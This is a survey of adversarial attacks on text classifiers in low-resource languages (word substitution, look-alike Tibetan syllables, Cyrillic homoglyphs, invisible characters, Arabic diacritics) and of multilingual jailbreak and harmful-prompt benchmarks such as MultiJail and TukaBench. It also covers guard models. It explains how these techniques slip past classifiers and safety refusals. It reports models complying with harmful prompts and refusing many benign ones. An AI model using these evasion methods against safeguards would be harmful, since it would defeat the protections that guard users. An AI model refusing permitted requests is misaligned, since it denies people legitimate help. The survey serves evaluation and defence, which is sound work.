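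An attack that lacks language tools to check its altered texts can have a higher success rate than the English original because it accepts worse texts. Even with all its checks, the English TextFooler makes mistakes, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about showing someone ransom money. Two native speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, and the labels of the two versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs.

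### TextFooler in 70 languages

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, adapted two other English attacks, BAE and CLARE, to German, French, Spanish and Arabic. They removed the stop-word and part-of-speech checks but could keep the sentence encoder because a multilingual one was available. For their own attack, they trained a multilingual model to write adversarial paraphrases. They had to add a language detector to the training to keep the paraphrases in the language of the original text.

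*Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) covers 70 languages and language varieties, most of which have no sentence encoder. It uses the classes of Joshi and colleagues to group them into 29 low-resource (classes 1 and 2), 33 medium-resource (classes 3 and 4) and 8 high-resource (class 5). It includes no class 0 languages.

| Step in TextFooler | What the English version uses | What Lent used |
|---|---|---|
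| Rank words by importance | The victim model | The same |
| Skip stop words | Ready-made lists | Nothing |
| Find substitutes | Synonym embeddings, similarity above 0.7 | FastText embeddings, similarity of at least 0.6 |
| Match the part of speech | A tagger | Nothing, since only 45 of the 70 languages have a readily available tagger |
| Compare the sentences | A sentence encoder | Nothing; the first text that flips the label is the result |

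FastText offers word embeddings for 157 languages, but it was not trained to find synonyms. It gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and these can include opposites. Lent dropped the checks for all the languages, including English, so the comparison between languages is at least fair in this respect.

The attacks were on topic classifiers trained on two small datasets that exist in all 70 languages. Taxi1500 has 860 training texts, which are Bible verses on six topics, and SIB-200 has 701, which are sentences from Wikimedia sites on seven topics. Lent fine-tuned eight language models on each language. Four were Goldfish models, which are small, monolingual and trained on between 5 MB and 1 GB of text. The others were the multilingual models mBERT, XLM-R (in two sizes) and Glot500, which covers 511 languages. The attacks used only texts that the model had classified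 correctly, an average of 134 for each language and model.

For comparison, Lent also translated each text into Zulu and back and gave the result to the classifier. The table shows the attack success rates of TextFooler and round-trip translation, in that order, for five of the eight models on the 45 languages that all eight support.

| Victim | SIB-200, low | SIB-200, medium | SIB-200, high | Taxi1500, low | Taxi1500, medium | Taxi1500, high |
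|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 5 MB | 84% / 37% | 90% / 36% | 77% / 33% | 84% / 38% | 85% / 40% | 82% / 39% |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 50% / 15% | 45% / 17% | 34% / 12% | 65% / 21% | 73% / 26% | 70% / 23% |
| mBERT | 57% / 34% | 50% / 23% | 45% / 14% | 63% / 32% | 72% / 27% | 68% / 24% |
| XLM-R large | 39% / 13% | 34% / 15% | 26% / 11% | 58% / 20% | 64% / 23% | 58% / 18% |
| Glot500 | 42% / 14% | 45% / 14% | 33% / 11% | 52% / 19% | 58% / 18% | 54% / 14% |

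TextFooler succeeds far more often than round-trip translation. Lent concludes that security tests that rely on machine translation may underestimate the danger. That seems right, although the comparison is uneven because TextFooler tries substitute words until the label flips, while round-trip translation gets one attempt.

It is less clear whether classifiers for low-resource languages are easier to fool. On SIB-200, attacks succeed more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones with every model. On Taxi1500, attacks succeed most often in medium-resource languages with every model, and the rates for low-resource languages are mostly similar to or lower than those for high-resource languages. The quality of the attack also varies by language, because poor word embeddings produce poor substitute words, so a low success rate can result from either a weak attack or a robust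 classifier.

The low-resource group in the table is also limited to the eight entries, out of 29, that all the models cover: Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Telugu, Kyrgyz, and Norwegian twice, because the list has separate entries for "Norwegian" and "Norwegian Bokmål". None of these languages is African. With all 70 languages included, the gap on SIB-200 widens. For XLM-R large, the success rate is 53% for low-resource languages and 24% for high-resource ones. On Taxi1500, the same model's rates are 62% and 59%.

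The Goldfish models with the least training text were the easiest to fool. Lent argues that model size and the number of training languages both help a model resist attacks, but that neither guarantees it will. The largest model was not always the hardest to fool, and the 1 GB Goldfish models did better than the larger mBERT on SIB-200 but slightly worse on Taxi1500.

To check the altered texts, Lent asked one native or highly proficient speaker of each of eight languages to judge ten SIB-200 pairs. In 75 of the 80 pairs (93.75%), the speaker thought the original label still held. Only 29 of the altered texts (36.25%) were both fluent and grammatical. Another 25 were awkward, 13 were ungrammatical and 13 were both.

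The 93.75% is similar to the English result but came from an easier test. The English judges had to label the texts, while Lent's annotators saw both versions along with the correct topic and had to judge whether the change could lead a reasonably trained classifier away from that topic. It is also hard to change a text's topic by replacing a word or two. The annotators found some antonyms among the substitutes, which may leave a travel article about travel but could make the original label wrong in a sentiment dataset.

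The sample of 80 pairs is also small, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. Only 20 pairs came from languages in the low-resource group, ten in Haitian Creole and ten in Norwegian. The check therefore supports using this attack on topic classifiers in general, but it provides almost no evidence about any one low-resource language.

### Letters, look-alikes and invisible characters

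An attacker who has no source of synonyms for a language can change letters instead. But English attacks such as DeepWordBug imitate typing errors in the Latin alphabet. Deleting a random letter from an English word usually leaves a believable typo. Lent points out that deleting a Chinese character can change the meaning, and that a more natural Chinese error is a different character with the same sound or a similar shape. In Arabic, swapping letters at the start or end of a word can produce combinations that the script doesn't allow.

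*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani et al., 2024) describes two earlier attacks that Alshemali and Kalita developed for Arabic. One adds letters to an adjective so that it no longer agrees with its noun in number, gender or definiteness. The other swaps letters that learners of Arabic often confuse, usually because the letters look alike.

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, insert diacritics, the small marks that show vowels and that writers of Arabic usually leave out. This reduced the accuracy of some sentiment classifiers by 92%. The size of the effect probably owes much to the training data, which consisted of tweets without diacritics. Removing diacritics from a text before classifying it would prevent this attack. The added diacritics can also change the meaning for human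 readers, because a different vowel can turn one Arabic word into another.

Some changes exploit how computers store text. Cao and colleagues give the example of the Latin letter x and the Cyrillic letter х, which look identical on screen but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A classifier processes a word with one Cyrillic letter as an unfamiliar string, even though the word looks normal to a reader. They also cite the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character. English doesn't use it, so a filter can delete it from English text. Persian uses it in many prefixes, suffixes and compound words, so the same filter would damage ordinary Persian text, and a detector that flags the character would raise false alarms.

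Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, found that a standard collection of Tibetan news titles had spaces between syllables where Tibetan requires a mark called a tsheg. Restoring the tsheg raised the accuracy of the larger of their two classifiers from 67.9% to 70.4%. Anyone who builds an attack dataset from such a collection has to use the same separator in the clean and altered texts. If only the altered texts contained the tsheg, a detector could get a perfect score just by checking for it.

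### Three Tibetan attacks and the AdvTS benchmark

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel letters, which combine into syllables according to strict rules, and one or more syllables form a word. An attacker can therefore work with syllables as a unit between the letter and the word. The three attacks used to build the Tibetan benchmark AdvTS all use this unit.

The oldest, TSAttacker, is close to TextFooler. It takes substitute syllables from FastText's Tibetan embeddings, which cover 7,652 syllables after Cao and colleagues removed entries such as "MP3". A substitute's vector has to lie within 45 degrees of the original's, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.71. For each syllable i, the attack finds the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct label most and records the fall as ΔPᵢ. It also replaces the syllable with a marker for an unknown syllable and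 records that fall as Sᵢ. It then makes the substitutions in descending order of

Hᵢ = softmax(Sᵢ) × ΔPᵢ,

where softmax turns the values of S for the whole text into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack thus starts with syllables that matter to the victim and for which it has a damaging substitute.

Cao and colleagues report attack success rates between 64% and 76% on news titles, news articles and sentiment data. They attacked two sizes of CINO, a multilingual model for minority languages of China. These rates apparently include texts that the model had already misclassified, because the method counts any change of label as a success. On the sentiment data, the attack's success rate against the smaller model was 63.8%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 22.4 points. With two labels, both figures fit if 43.1% of the texts went from right to wrong and 20.7% went from wrong to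 right. Since the model classified about 75% of the texts correctly before the attack, the success rate on those texts would be roughly 57%, which is the rate to compare with Lent's.

The second attack, TSTricker, uses masked language models to suggest syllables or whole words that fit the context, much as BAE does in English. The third, TSCheater, replaces syllables with ones that look similar. *TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024) turned 18,833 Tibetan syllables into small images and scored the similarity of every pair. Identical images score 1, and the attack accepts substitutes that score above 0.8.

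Replacing Tibetan syllables with similar-looking ones is best justified on the grounds that a reader takes the wrong syllable for a typing error, or doesn't notice it, and understands the intended word. The attack has instead been justified by the claim that syllables which look similar also have similar meanings, which is doubtful as a general rule: in English, "bat" and "bag" look similar but have unrelated meanings. The difference matters for detection, because a good Tibetan spell-checker might catch a misspelling but not a synonym.

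On news titles, TSTricker lowered Tibetan-BERT's accuracy by 51 points, TSCheater by 50 when it replaced words and 47 when it replaced syllables, and TSAttacker by 34. But TSTricker's word version changed about ten letters per title, while TSCheater's syllable version changed fewer than two.

Cao and colleagues then used all three attacks to build AdvTS, with Tibetan-BERT as the victim. They first discarded texts whose edit distance from the original was more than 10% of the text's length. Edit distance is the smallest number of letters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. (*TSCheater* describes the filter as removing texts below 10%, which must be a slip.) They kept a remaining text only if all three annotators gave it a 4 or a 5. A 4 meant that the annotator noticed only a slight change in appearance or meaning after five seconds of careful reading, and a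 5 meant that they noticed none.

AdvTS contains 593 texts, of which 345 are news titles and 248 are sentiment texts. The reported falls in accuracy imply that the attacks succeeded at least 3,484 times on the two test sets, so at most 17% of the successful texts made it into AdvTS. AdvGLUE reports a similar result in English. This suggests that success rates measured without a human check, including most of those in this section, count many texts that shouldn't qualify as successful attacks.

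| Attack | Substitutes come from | News titles in AdvTS | Sentiment texts in AdvTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | Similar embeddings | 89 | 78 |
| TSTricker | Masked language models | 30 | 19 |
| TSCheater | Similar appearance | 226 | 151 |

TSTricker was the most effective attack on the news classifier but contributed only 8% of the texts in AdvTS, partly because the filter favours attacks that change few letters. The annotators' instructions also favour look-alikes, since they mention appearance as well as meaning. As a result, almost two thirds of AdvTS comes from TSCheater, and a detector's score on the dataset would mainly reflect how well it finds look-alike syllables.

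Cao and colleagues ran three sizes of CINO on the benchmark. The models' accuracies, averaged over two tasks, were 56.1%, 55.7% and 57.3%. They sorted news titles into twelve topics with 48% to 54% accuracy. On sentiment they were right 61% to 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In the TSAttacker study, the middle-sized CINO model had an accuracy of 68% on ordinary news titles and 75% on ordinary sentiment texts, compared with 48% and 63% on AdvTS. The attacks probably reduced its accuracy by more than these differences, because the original texts behind AdvTS were likely easier than average. Tibetan-BERT should have classified them correctly before the attack. Cao and colleagues don't report CINO's accuracy on those 593 originals, which would show how much the attacks reduced it.

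AdvTS is meant to grow, because newer models may be immune to attacks on older ones, which weakens a fixed benchmark. HITL-GAT, the software built for it, takes a user through fine-tuning a victim model, attacking it, filtering and annotating the results, and testing new models on them. The user can repeat the process when a new model, dataset or attack appears. The software and the Tibetan case study are public.

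### Bangla: five attacks and a defence

The Bangla benchmark destroR is broader than AdvTS but has no human check. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four sentiment datasets, which range from 1,957 YouTube comments to 35,266 social media posts. BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT are specific to Bangla, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 cover Indian languages, and XLM-RoBERTa covers about 100 languages.

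The five attacks are TextFooler, BAE and three new ones. The first new attack uses a Bangla model to paraphrase the text, the second translates the text into English and back, and the third, the "one-hot word swap", masks important words and uses XLM-RoBERTa to fill the gaps. The similarity check uses LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, instead of an English sentence encoder, and requires a similarity of at least 0.7.

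The best-known figure from destroR, BAE's success rate of 54.2%, is easy to misread because Ahmed and colleagues measured it on models that had already gone through adversarial training. They had added altered texts with the correct labels to the training data, and they compared three versions of this training.

| Attack | Mean | Trained on all attack types | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations |
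|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 54.2% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| TextFooler | 32.1% | 30.9% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Back-translation | 21.5% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 20.9% |
| Paraphrase | 15.3% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| One-hot word swap | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on all types of attack gave the lowest attack success rates, though it only tied for lowest on the word swap. The advantage was small, at most 4.5 percentage points. The table has no column for models without adversarial training, so it can't show how much either varied or narrow training helps.

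An earlier test in the same study suggests that the benefit of adversarial training may be modest. On one BanglaBERT classifier without adversarial training, the paraphrase attack succeeded on about 13% of texts and back-translation on 14% to 18%. On the adversarially trained BanglaBERT models, the average success rates were 16.3% for paraphrase and 23.4% for back-translation. Because the datasets and classifiers differ, these higher rates don't mean that the training made the models more vulnerable, but they give no evidence that it helped. Only the word-swap attack became less successful, falling from between 26% and 31% on the single classifier to 0.2%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this drop to XLM-RoBERTa, whose replacement words seldom suit Bangla, and recommend using a Bangla model instead.

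BAE's lead over the other attacks also needs a human check, because BAE picks words that fit the sentence, and in English those words often reversed its sentiment. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short Bangla texts, and one of their examples of a successful paraphrase attack changed the meaning. Back-translation's success rate may instead be understated, because it sometimes returns the original sentence unchanged, which counts as a failed attack.

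MuRIL was the hardest model to fool with almost every attack, and the two Bangla models were generally the easiest. The BAE attack, for example, succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL and 64.2% against BanglishBERT. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that MuRIL's broader vocabulary of word pieces makes it less dependent on single words. All the results come from a single random seed, so small differences between models may be noise, but the 24-point gap between MuRIL and BanglishBERT is large.

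### Other languages, and whether anyone has tested detectors

Joshi and colleagues put Arabic in the same resource class as English, but Alajmi and colleagues count it as low-resource. Alshahrani and colleagues had enough tools for Arabic to keep all of TextFooler's checks. An Arabic BERT model suggests 50 substitutes for a word, an Arabic tagger checks the part of speech, and a multilingual encoder compares the sentences. Against a BERT classifier, the attack succeeded on 51% of hotel reviews and 26% of social media posts in dialect. These rates are based on all 1,000 texts sampled, including any that the classifier had got wrong before the attack. The "accuracy" they report is the classifier's average prediction score, so it isn't comparable with accuracy in the other studies.

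Alajmi and colleagues tried six attacks on five models: three that change characters, two that change words and one that paraphrases. Changing conjunctions lowered accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 76% on average.

| Study | Language | Texts | Attacks | Check of meaning | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTS, Cao and colleagues | Tibetan | 593 altered texts | 3 | Three annotators, all of whom had to accept a text | Public, with code and victim models |
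| destroR, Ahmed and colleagues | Bangla | Test splits of four datasets with 43,907 texts in total | 5 | Automatic only | Public, with code and victim models |
| Lent | 70 languages | 134 attacked texts on average per language and model | 2 | 80 pairs in eight languages | Code promised on publication |
| Alshahrani and colleagues | Arabic | 1,000 attacked texts from each of two datasets | 1 | Four human evaluators | Examples in the paper |
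| Alajmi and colleagues | Arabic | Drawn from about 16,000 tweets | 6 | Automatic similarity scores | Examples in the paper |

Lent's study covers 70 languages, including Urdu, Vietnamese, Uyghur, Amharic and Yoruba. It reports success rates for groups of languages and has no table for individual ones, so it offers a way of making attacks in Urdu or Amharic but no benchmark for either. Its human check didn't cover any of the five languages named here.

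None of the studies in the table reports testing a detector. The Bangla and Arabic studies defend their classifiers with adversarial training, which aims to make a classifier label adversarial text correctly, not flag it. Alshahrani and colleagues found that it restored at least 2% of accuracy. Alajmi and colleagues found that it made their models more robust overall but left them vulnerable to character changes. They also review several detectors from earlier work, including one that uses word frequencies, but don't run them on their Arabic attacks.

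Running a detector on the public sets would not be difficult. For every attack in destroR, Ahmed and colleagues store the original text, the altered text, the victim model's predictions and confidence, and whether the attack succeeded. The records therefore include failed attacks, which most English benchmarks leave out. They are enough to run MSP, a detector that flags texts when the victim model's confidence is low.

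The confidence figures for the single BanglaBERT classifier give a rough idea of how well MSP might detect attacks. The classifier's confidence averaged about 51% on successful attacks. On texts whose label the attack failed to change, it had averaged 77% before the attack. That gap would help MSP, although the texts whose label changed may have been uncertain cases from the start. But confidence averaged only 60% on clean texts that the classifier got wrong, so MSP would probably flag many of these as attacks. Less accurate classifiers will produce more of these false alarms, and classifiers trained on little data tend to be less accurate.

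RDE, the detector that models clusters of clean texts, needs more training data than Lent's datasets contain. In both Taxi1500 and SIB-200, the rarest topic must have fewer than 100 training texts in each language, which is too few for RDE's standard calculation with 100 dimensions. The Tibetan sentiment dataset has about 4,000 training texts for each label, so RDE could run on it as designed.

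## Which collections of harmful and adversarial prompts exist in low-resource languages?

In a low-resource language, harmful prompts are easier to collect than altered texts, because they require translators or writers but no synonym dictionary or victim model. Even so, few collections focus on these languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that test general language ability. So there are people who can write test data in these languages, but they have mostly written other kinds of test.

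### Translating, adapting or writing prompts

Someone building a prompt collection can translate English prompts, adapt them to local life (often called transcreation), or have people write new ones. For example, they might want a Swahili version, for Kenya, of the harmless question "How do I get a refund for an Amtrak ticket?"

Translating an English question about an American railway into Swahili produces a question few Kenyans would ask, but it keeps the content the same. If a model answers the English version and fails on the Swahili one, the cause is either the language or a translation error.

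An adaptation might replace Amtrak with the train from Nairobi to Mombasa, which a Kenyan could well ask about. But this changes the subject as well as the language, so the builder also has to test the adapted question in English to find out which change matters.

A Kenyan writing a question from scratch might use the mix of Swahili and English common in Nairobi to ask how to get change back from a minibus conductor. The wording and situation are real, but the question has no English counterpart for comparison.

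Translating harmful prompts also misses harms that don't exist in the source language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. A translator working from a list of English insults has no reason to include it.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns that translation systems can also add or hide toxic content, in which case the label copied from the English original may be wrong.

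Most benchmarks combine methods of sourcing prompts. Mustafa and Wu classify 25 of the 37 as hybrids, 8 as fully native, 2 as fully translated and 2 as fully machine-generated. According to *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), one native set, Aya Red-teaming, contains harmful prompts collected directly in eight languages, with each prompt labelled "global" or "local".

### MultiJail, XSafety and LinguaSafe

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, the early reference dataset. It contains 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's dataset of attempts to make a model misbehave. Native speakers translated these into nine other languages, for a total of 3,150 prompts covering 18 categories of harm. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each of which makes up less than 0.1%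 of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. That target still allows about nine bad prompts per language, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports some severe mistranslations.

Despite its name, MultiJail is mainly a set of harmful prompts, not jailbreaks. Deng and colleagues tested the prompts unchanged to imitate an ordinary speaker, and with a well-known jailbreak instruction added to imitate an attacker. GPT-4 responded unsafely to 1% of the unchanged prompts in English and to an average of 10% in the three low-resource languages. The models tested were from 2023, and later reruns of MultiJail show a less regular pattern.

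In a side experiment, they translated the jailbreak instruction as well as the prompt, and ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the steepest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instruction, so the lower rate may not mean the model was safer. They did label irrelevant or incoherent responses as "invalid", but their headline figure is the unsafe rate alone.

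XSafety (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023, *All Languages Matter*) is larger but hardly covers low-resource languages. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, including Bengali and Hindi. Most came from a Chinese dataset. The researchers removed items specific to China, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professionals to proofread the results twice. The prompts cover 14 safety issues, six of which are "instruction attacks", such as attempts to override the user's request.

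Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *LinguaSafe* using all three construction methods. It has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, of which they class Malay and Bengali as low-resource. In their samples of 500 prompts per language, a language model's unrevised translations had errors in 71% of cases in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After automatic revision and human correction, the rates were 12% and 3%.

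The native part of LinguaSafe comes mostly from web forums and social media. Ning and colleagues selected the harmful texts with two guard models, including Llama Guard 3, so harmful texts that both models missed are probably absent. A guard model related to those two could score better on this part than it would on real traffic. Only a fraction of LinguaSafe is native. Zhang, Patel and colleagues point out that the native prompts have no matching versions in other languages.

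### TukaBench

TukaBench (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yorùbá and isiXhosa. It has 986 prompts per language, divided into five components, and extends JailbreakBench, a widely used English benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

| Component | Prompts | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Afri-JBB-Harm | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, translated with their Western setting |
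| Afri-JBB-Benign | 100 | JailbreakBench's benign prompts, translated |
| Afri-JBB-Culture | 100 | The same harmful prompts, adapted to African settings and then translated |
| AfriJail-Mono | 343 | New harmful prompts by writers in Nigeria, in English at first, then translated and localized |
| AfriJail-CS | 343 | AfriJail-Mono with each prompt mixed with English |

The team ran out of time to validate the code-switched part of the isiXhosa set, which leaves 643 prompts in isiXhosa. The published results still include code-switching scores for the language.

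Akinode and colleagues first translated the prompts into six languages with Google Translate and into Yorùbá with a model trained on African languages, because Google Translate doesn't reliably preserve Yorùbá diacritics. Another program scored each translation from 0 to 1, and they retranslated those below 0.5. Two native speakers per language then divided the prompts between them, listed the errors and corrected the text. For the code-switched prompts, a model wrote a draft from three examples, and one bilingual speaker per language corrected it.

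AfriJail covers harms that JailbreakBench lacks, such as mobile-money scams and mob justice, but its African-language prompts are all translations. It also excludes prompts that GPT-5.2 refused too easily. This filtering makes AfriJail harder for models to refuse than an unfiltered set would be, so higher attack success rates on it don't by themselves show that African content gets past safeguards.

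Akinode and colleagues sent the harmful prompts to 16 models with no additional attack. GPT-4.1 acted as the judge and labelled each response as jailbroken (it does what the prompt asks), refused or deflected. The averages below exclude the code-switched prompts and isiXhosa.

| | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

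Attack success hardly changed, rising for ten models and falling for six. The printed figures for the 16 models actually average 16.7% in the African languages, which makes the difference even smaller. Deflection rose for every model except Gemma-3-27B.

The adapted prompts succeeded more often than the plain translations, and Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only by translation underestimate the risk in real use. However, the English versions of the adapted prompts also succeeded more often than the original English prompts. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3% to 23% in English and from 15% to 28% on average in the seven African languages. DeepSeek-3.2's rose from 0% to 12% in English and only from 19% to 20% in the African languages. So the content of the adapted prompts raises success rates even in English. African names and institutions may be the reason, but the adapted prompts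 are also more detailed than the originals, and Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets aren't equivalent.

### Why a low success rate is not evidence of safety

The attack success rate can be misleading because it counts both refusals and deflections as failed attacks, even if a model deflected only because it didn't understand the request. Attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 39.9% of the time in English and 38.1% in the African languages, so by this measure the model was slightly safer in the African languages. But it refused 56.3% of prompts in English and only 17.8% in the African languages, while its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%.

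A rough correction is to leave out the deflections. If J is the share of jailbroken responses and R the share of refusals, the success rate among the remaining responses is

J / (J + R).

The corrected figures for GPT-3.5 are 41% in English and 68% in the African languages. The corrected averages across the 16 models are 17% and 22%. The correction assumes the model would have treated the deflected prompts like the others, which nobody can know from these data.

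A model that improves at a language may start to comply with requests it used to misread. Grok-3 deflected 50% of the Amharic AfriJail prompts and complied with 13%, while its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected 27% and complied with 18%. But better understanding can also lead to more refusals. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the AfriJail prompts, GPT-4o's deflections fell by 8 points on average, and the attack success rate fell by 2 points. A high deflection rate therefore doesn't show whether a model would comply or refuse if it understood the prompts.

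The judge's instructions also define deflection broadly, as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive response, and a model may evade a harmful request deliberately. Gemini-3.1-Pro deflected 22% of the harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands. Zhang, Patel and colleagues looked specifically for incomprehension in Grok models' responses to MultiJail and found it in only 2.2%. Some of the 20.1% in TukaBench is probably evasion, but the rise from 6.1% is hard to explain without a loss of understanding.

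### How far LLM judges agree with native speakers

All the TukaBench figures so far depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To check those labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 responses, which came from five models answering 50 prompts in six languages. They used the majority label as the reference and excluded 85 responses on which all three annotators disagreed, 36 of them in Amharic.

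| Language | GPT-4.1's agreement with native speakers |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |
| All six | 65.1% |

The native speakers labelled 63% of the Amharic responses as deflected, so a judge that always answered "deflected" would have agreed with them about as often as GPT-4.1 did, and possibly more often. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the script contributes to the low agreement, because language models split Amharic's Ge'ez letters into many small pieces. Newer judges were only slightly better overall, with 69.5% agreement for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5.

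GPT-4.1 also seems to err towards labelling responses as refusals. The native speakers labelled 33% of the responses jailbroken, 35% refused and 32% deflected. For the same five models on the full set of prompts, GPT-4.1's labels average 18%, 66% and 16%. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, although Akinode and colleagues call the sample representative. If it is, GPT-4.1 labelled many jailbroken or deflected responses as refusals, and the true success rate in African languages is well above 17.2%.

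Deng and colleagues reported much better agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators in their preliminary test for MultiJail, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). But both GPT-4 and the annotators worked from Google Translate's English translations, so both would have missed anything lost in translation. TukaBench's annotators read the responses in their own language.

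An unreliable judge can create a difference between languages or hide one. Suppose that a is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as successes. The measured rate is then

s × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose the true rate is 30% in both languages. If the judge has a true positive rate (s) of 0.95 and a false positive rate (f) of 0.02 in English, the measured rate would be 29.9%. If the same judge has s = 0.60 and f = 0.10 in Amharic, the measured rate would be 25%, and Amharic would look safer. TukaBench has no human check of the English labels, so the gap between 15.8% and 17.2% is too small to interpret.

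A judge's errors also affect any detector trained or tested on its labels. A detector that labelled every Amharic response exactly as the native speakers did would match GPT-4.1's labels only 57% of the time, so it would score lower than a less accurate detector that made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1.

### Which sets can measure false alarms

Deng and colleagues deliberately left benign prompts out of MultiJail, so a detector that flags every prompt would get a perfect score on it. To measure a false positive rate, a dataset needs benign prompts in the same language as the harmful ones, preferably on the same subjects.

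TukaBench's benign prompts closely resemble its harmful ones. For example, a request for help with cheating in online exams is paired with a question about how to get an edge in them. Eight models refused 48% of the benign prompts in English and 40% in the six African languages on average, while deflections rose from 13% to 28%. The refusal rates are surprisingly high. The only judge instructions that Akinode and colleagues print describe the user's prompt as a harmful request. If they used the same wording for the benign prompts, the judge, GPT-4.1, may have mislabelled some ordinary answers.

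The benign set is also limited for testing detectors. It has only 100 prompts, so five false alarms would give a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. It also has no counterparts to the adapted and code-switched prompts, so a detector could do well on TukaBench by flagging every prompt that mixes languages or mentions an African city, and would then raise false alarms on everyday speech. The main text says the benign prompts keep their Western setting, but the appendix lists them among those that annotators were to adapt, so it is worth checking the prompts before using them.

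*SEALGuard* (2025) introduces SEALSBench, which has far more benign prompts. It contains 18,846 safe, 8,959 unsafe and 1,799 jailbreak prompts, translated from English using Google Translate into nine South-East Asian languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The error rates that Ning and colleagues found for unrevised translations are a reason for caution, but the safe and unsafe prompts went through the same translator, so a detector can't separate them just by spotting translated text.

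AFRIGUARD also includes benign prompts. Like UbuntuGuard, another African set, it is mainly for testing guard models. LinguaSafe's benign prompts are ones that models are likely to mistake for risky, so false positive rates on these and on TukaBench's benign prompts will probably be higher than on everyday requests.

| Set | Languages | Construction | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | Human translation | None |
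| XSafety | 10, including Bengali | Machine translation, proofread twice | None described |
| Aya Red-teaming | 8 | Native | None described |
| LinguaSafe | 12, including Bengali and Malay | Translated, adapted and native | Yes, borderline cases |
| SEALSBench | English and 9 South-East Asian languages | Machine translation | Yes, 18,846 per language |
| TukaBench | English and 7 African languages | Machine translation with human correction, partly adapted | Yes, 100 per language, for the translated prompts only |

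## How well do detectors and guard models work in these languages?

Guard models that work well in English usually do worse in African and South Asian languages, and some barely beat guessing. Detectors trained on translated attacks score much higher, but their developers tested them on prompts from the same English collection or templates as the training data. Almost every study uses its own data, so the methods are hard to rank.

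### How guard models work

Guard models label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Some are small classifiers. *CREST* (2025), for example, adds a final layer with two outputs to the multilingual model XLM-R and trains it on labelled safety data. Others are chat models trained further to write the label as text. An operator sends such a guard an instruction, the text to check and often a list of forbidden categories, and blocks the text if the answer is "unsafe". A general-purpose language model can do the same job with just an instruction and no extra training.

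A static guard applies a definition of harm that was fixed in training. A dynamic guard also reads a policy supplied by the operator. If a bank decides that its assistant must never promise a loan, a dynamic guard can apply the rule the same day, while a static guard would need new training.

The training data for guard models usually starts out in English. PolyGuard's developers report that it covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard's report 119, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind such guards relies heavily on machine translation. *IndicGuard* (2026) translates English data into Indic languages with Google Translate and keeps the original labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) translates each harmful prompt together with a matching harmless one, and its languages include Swahili, Amharic, Somali and four others from Africa. CREST trains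 on only 13 high-resource languages and relies on similarities between languages to cover 100, so the languages a guard supports can include some for which it had no safety training data.

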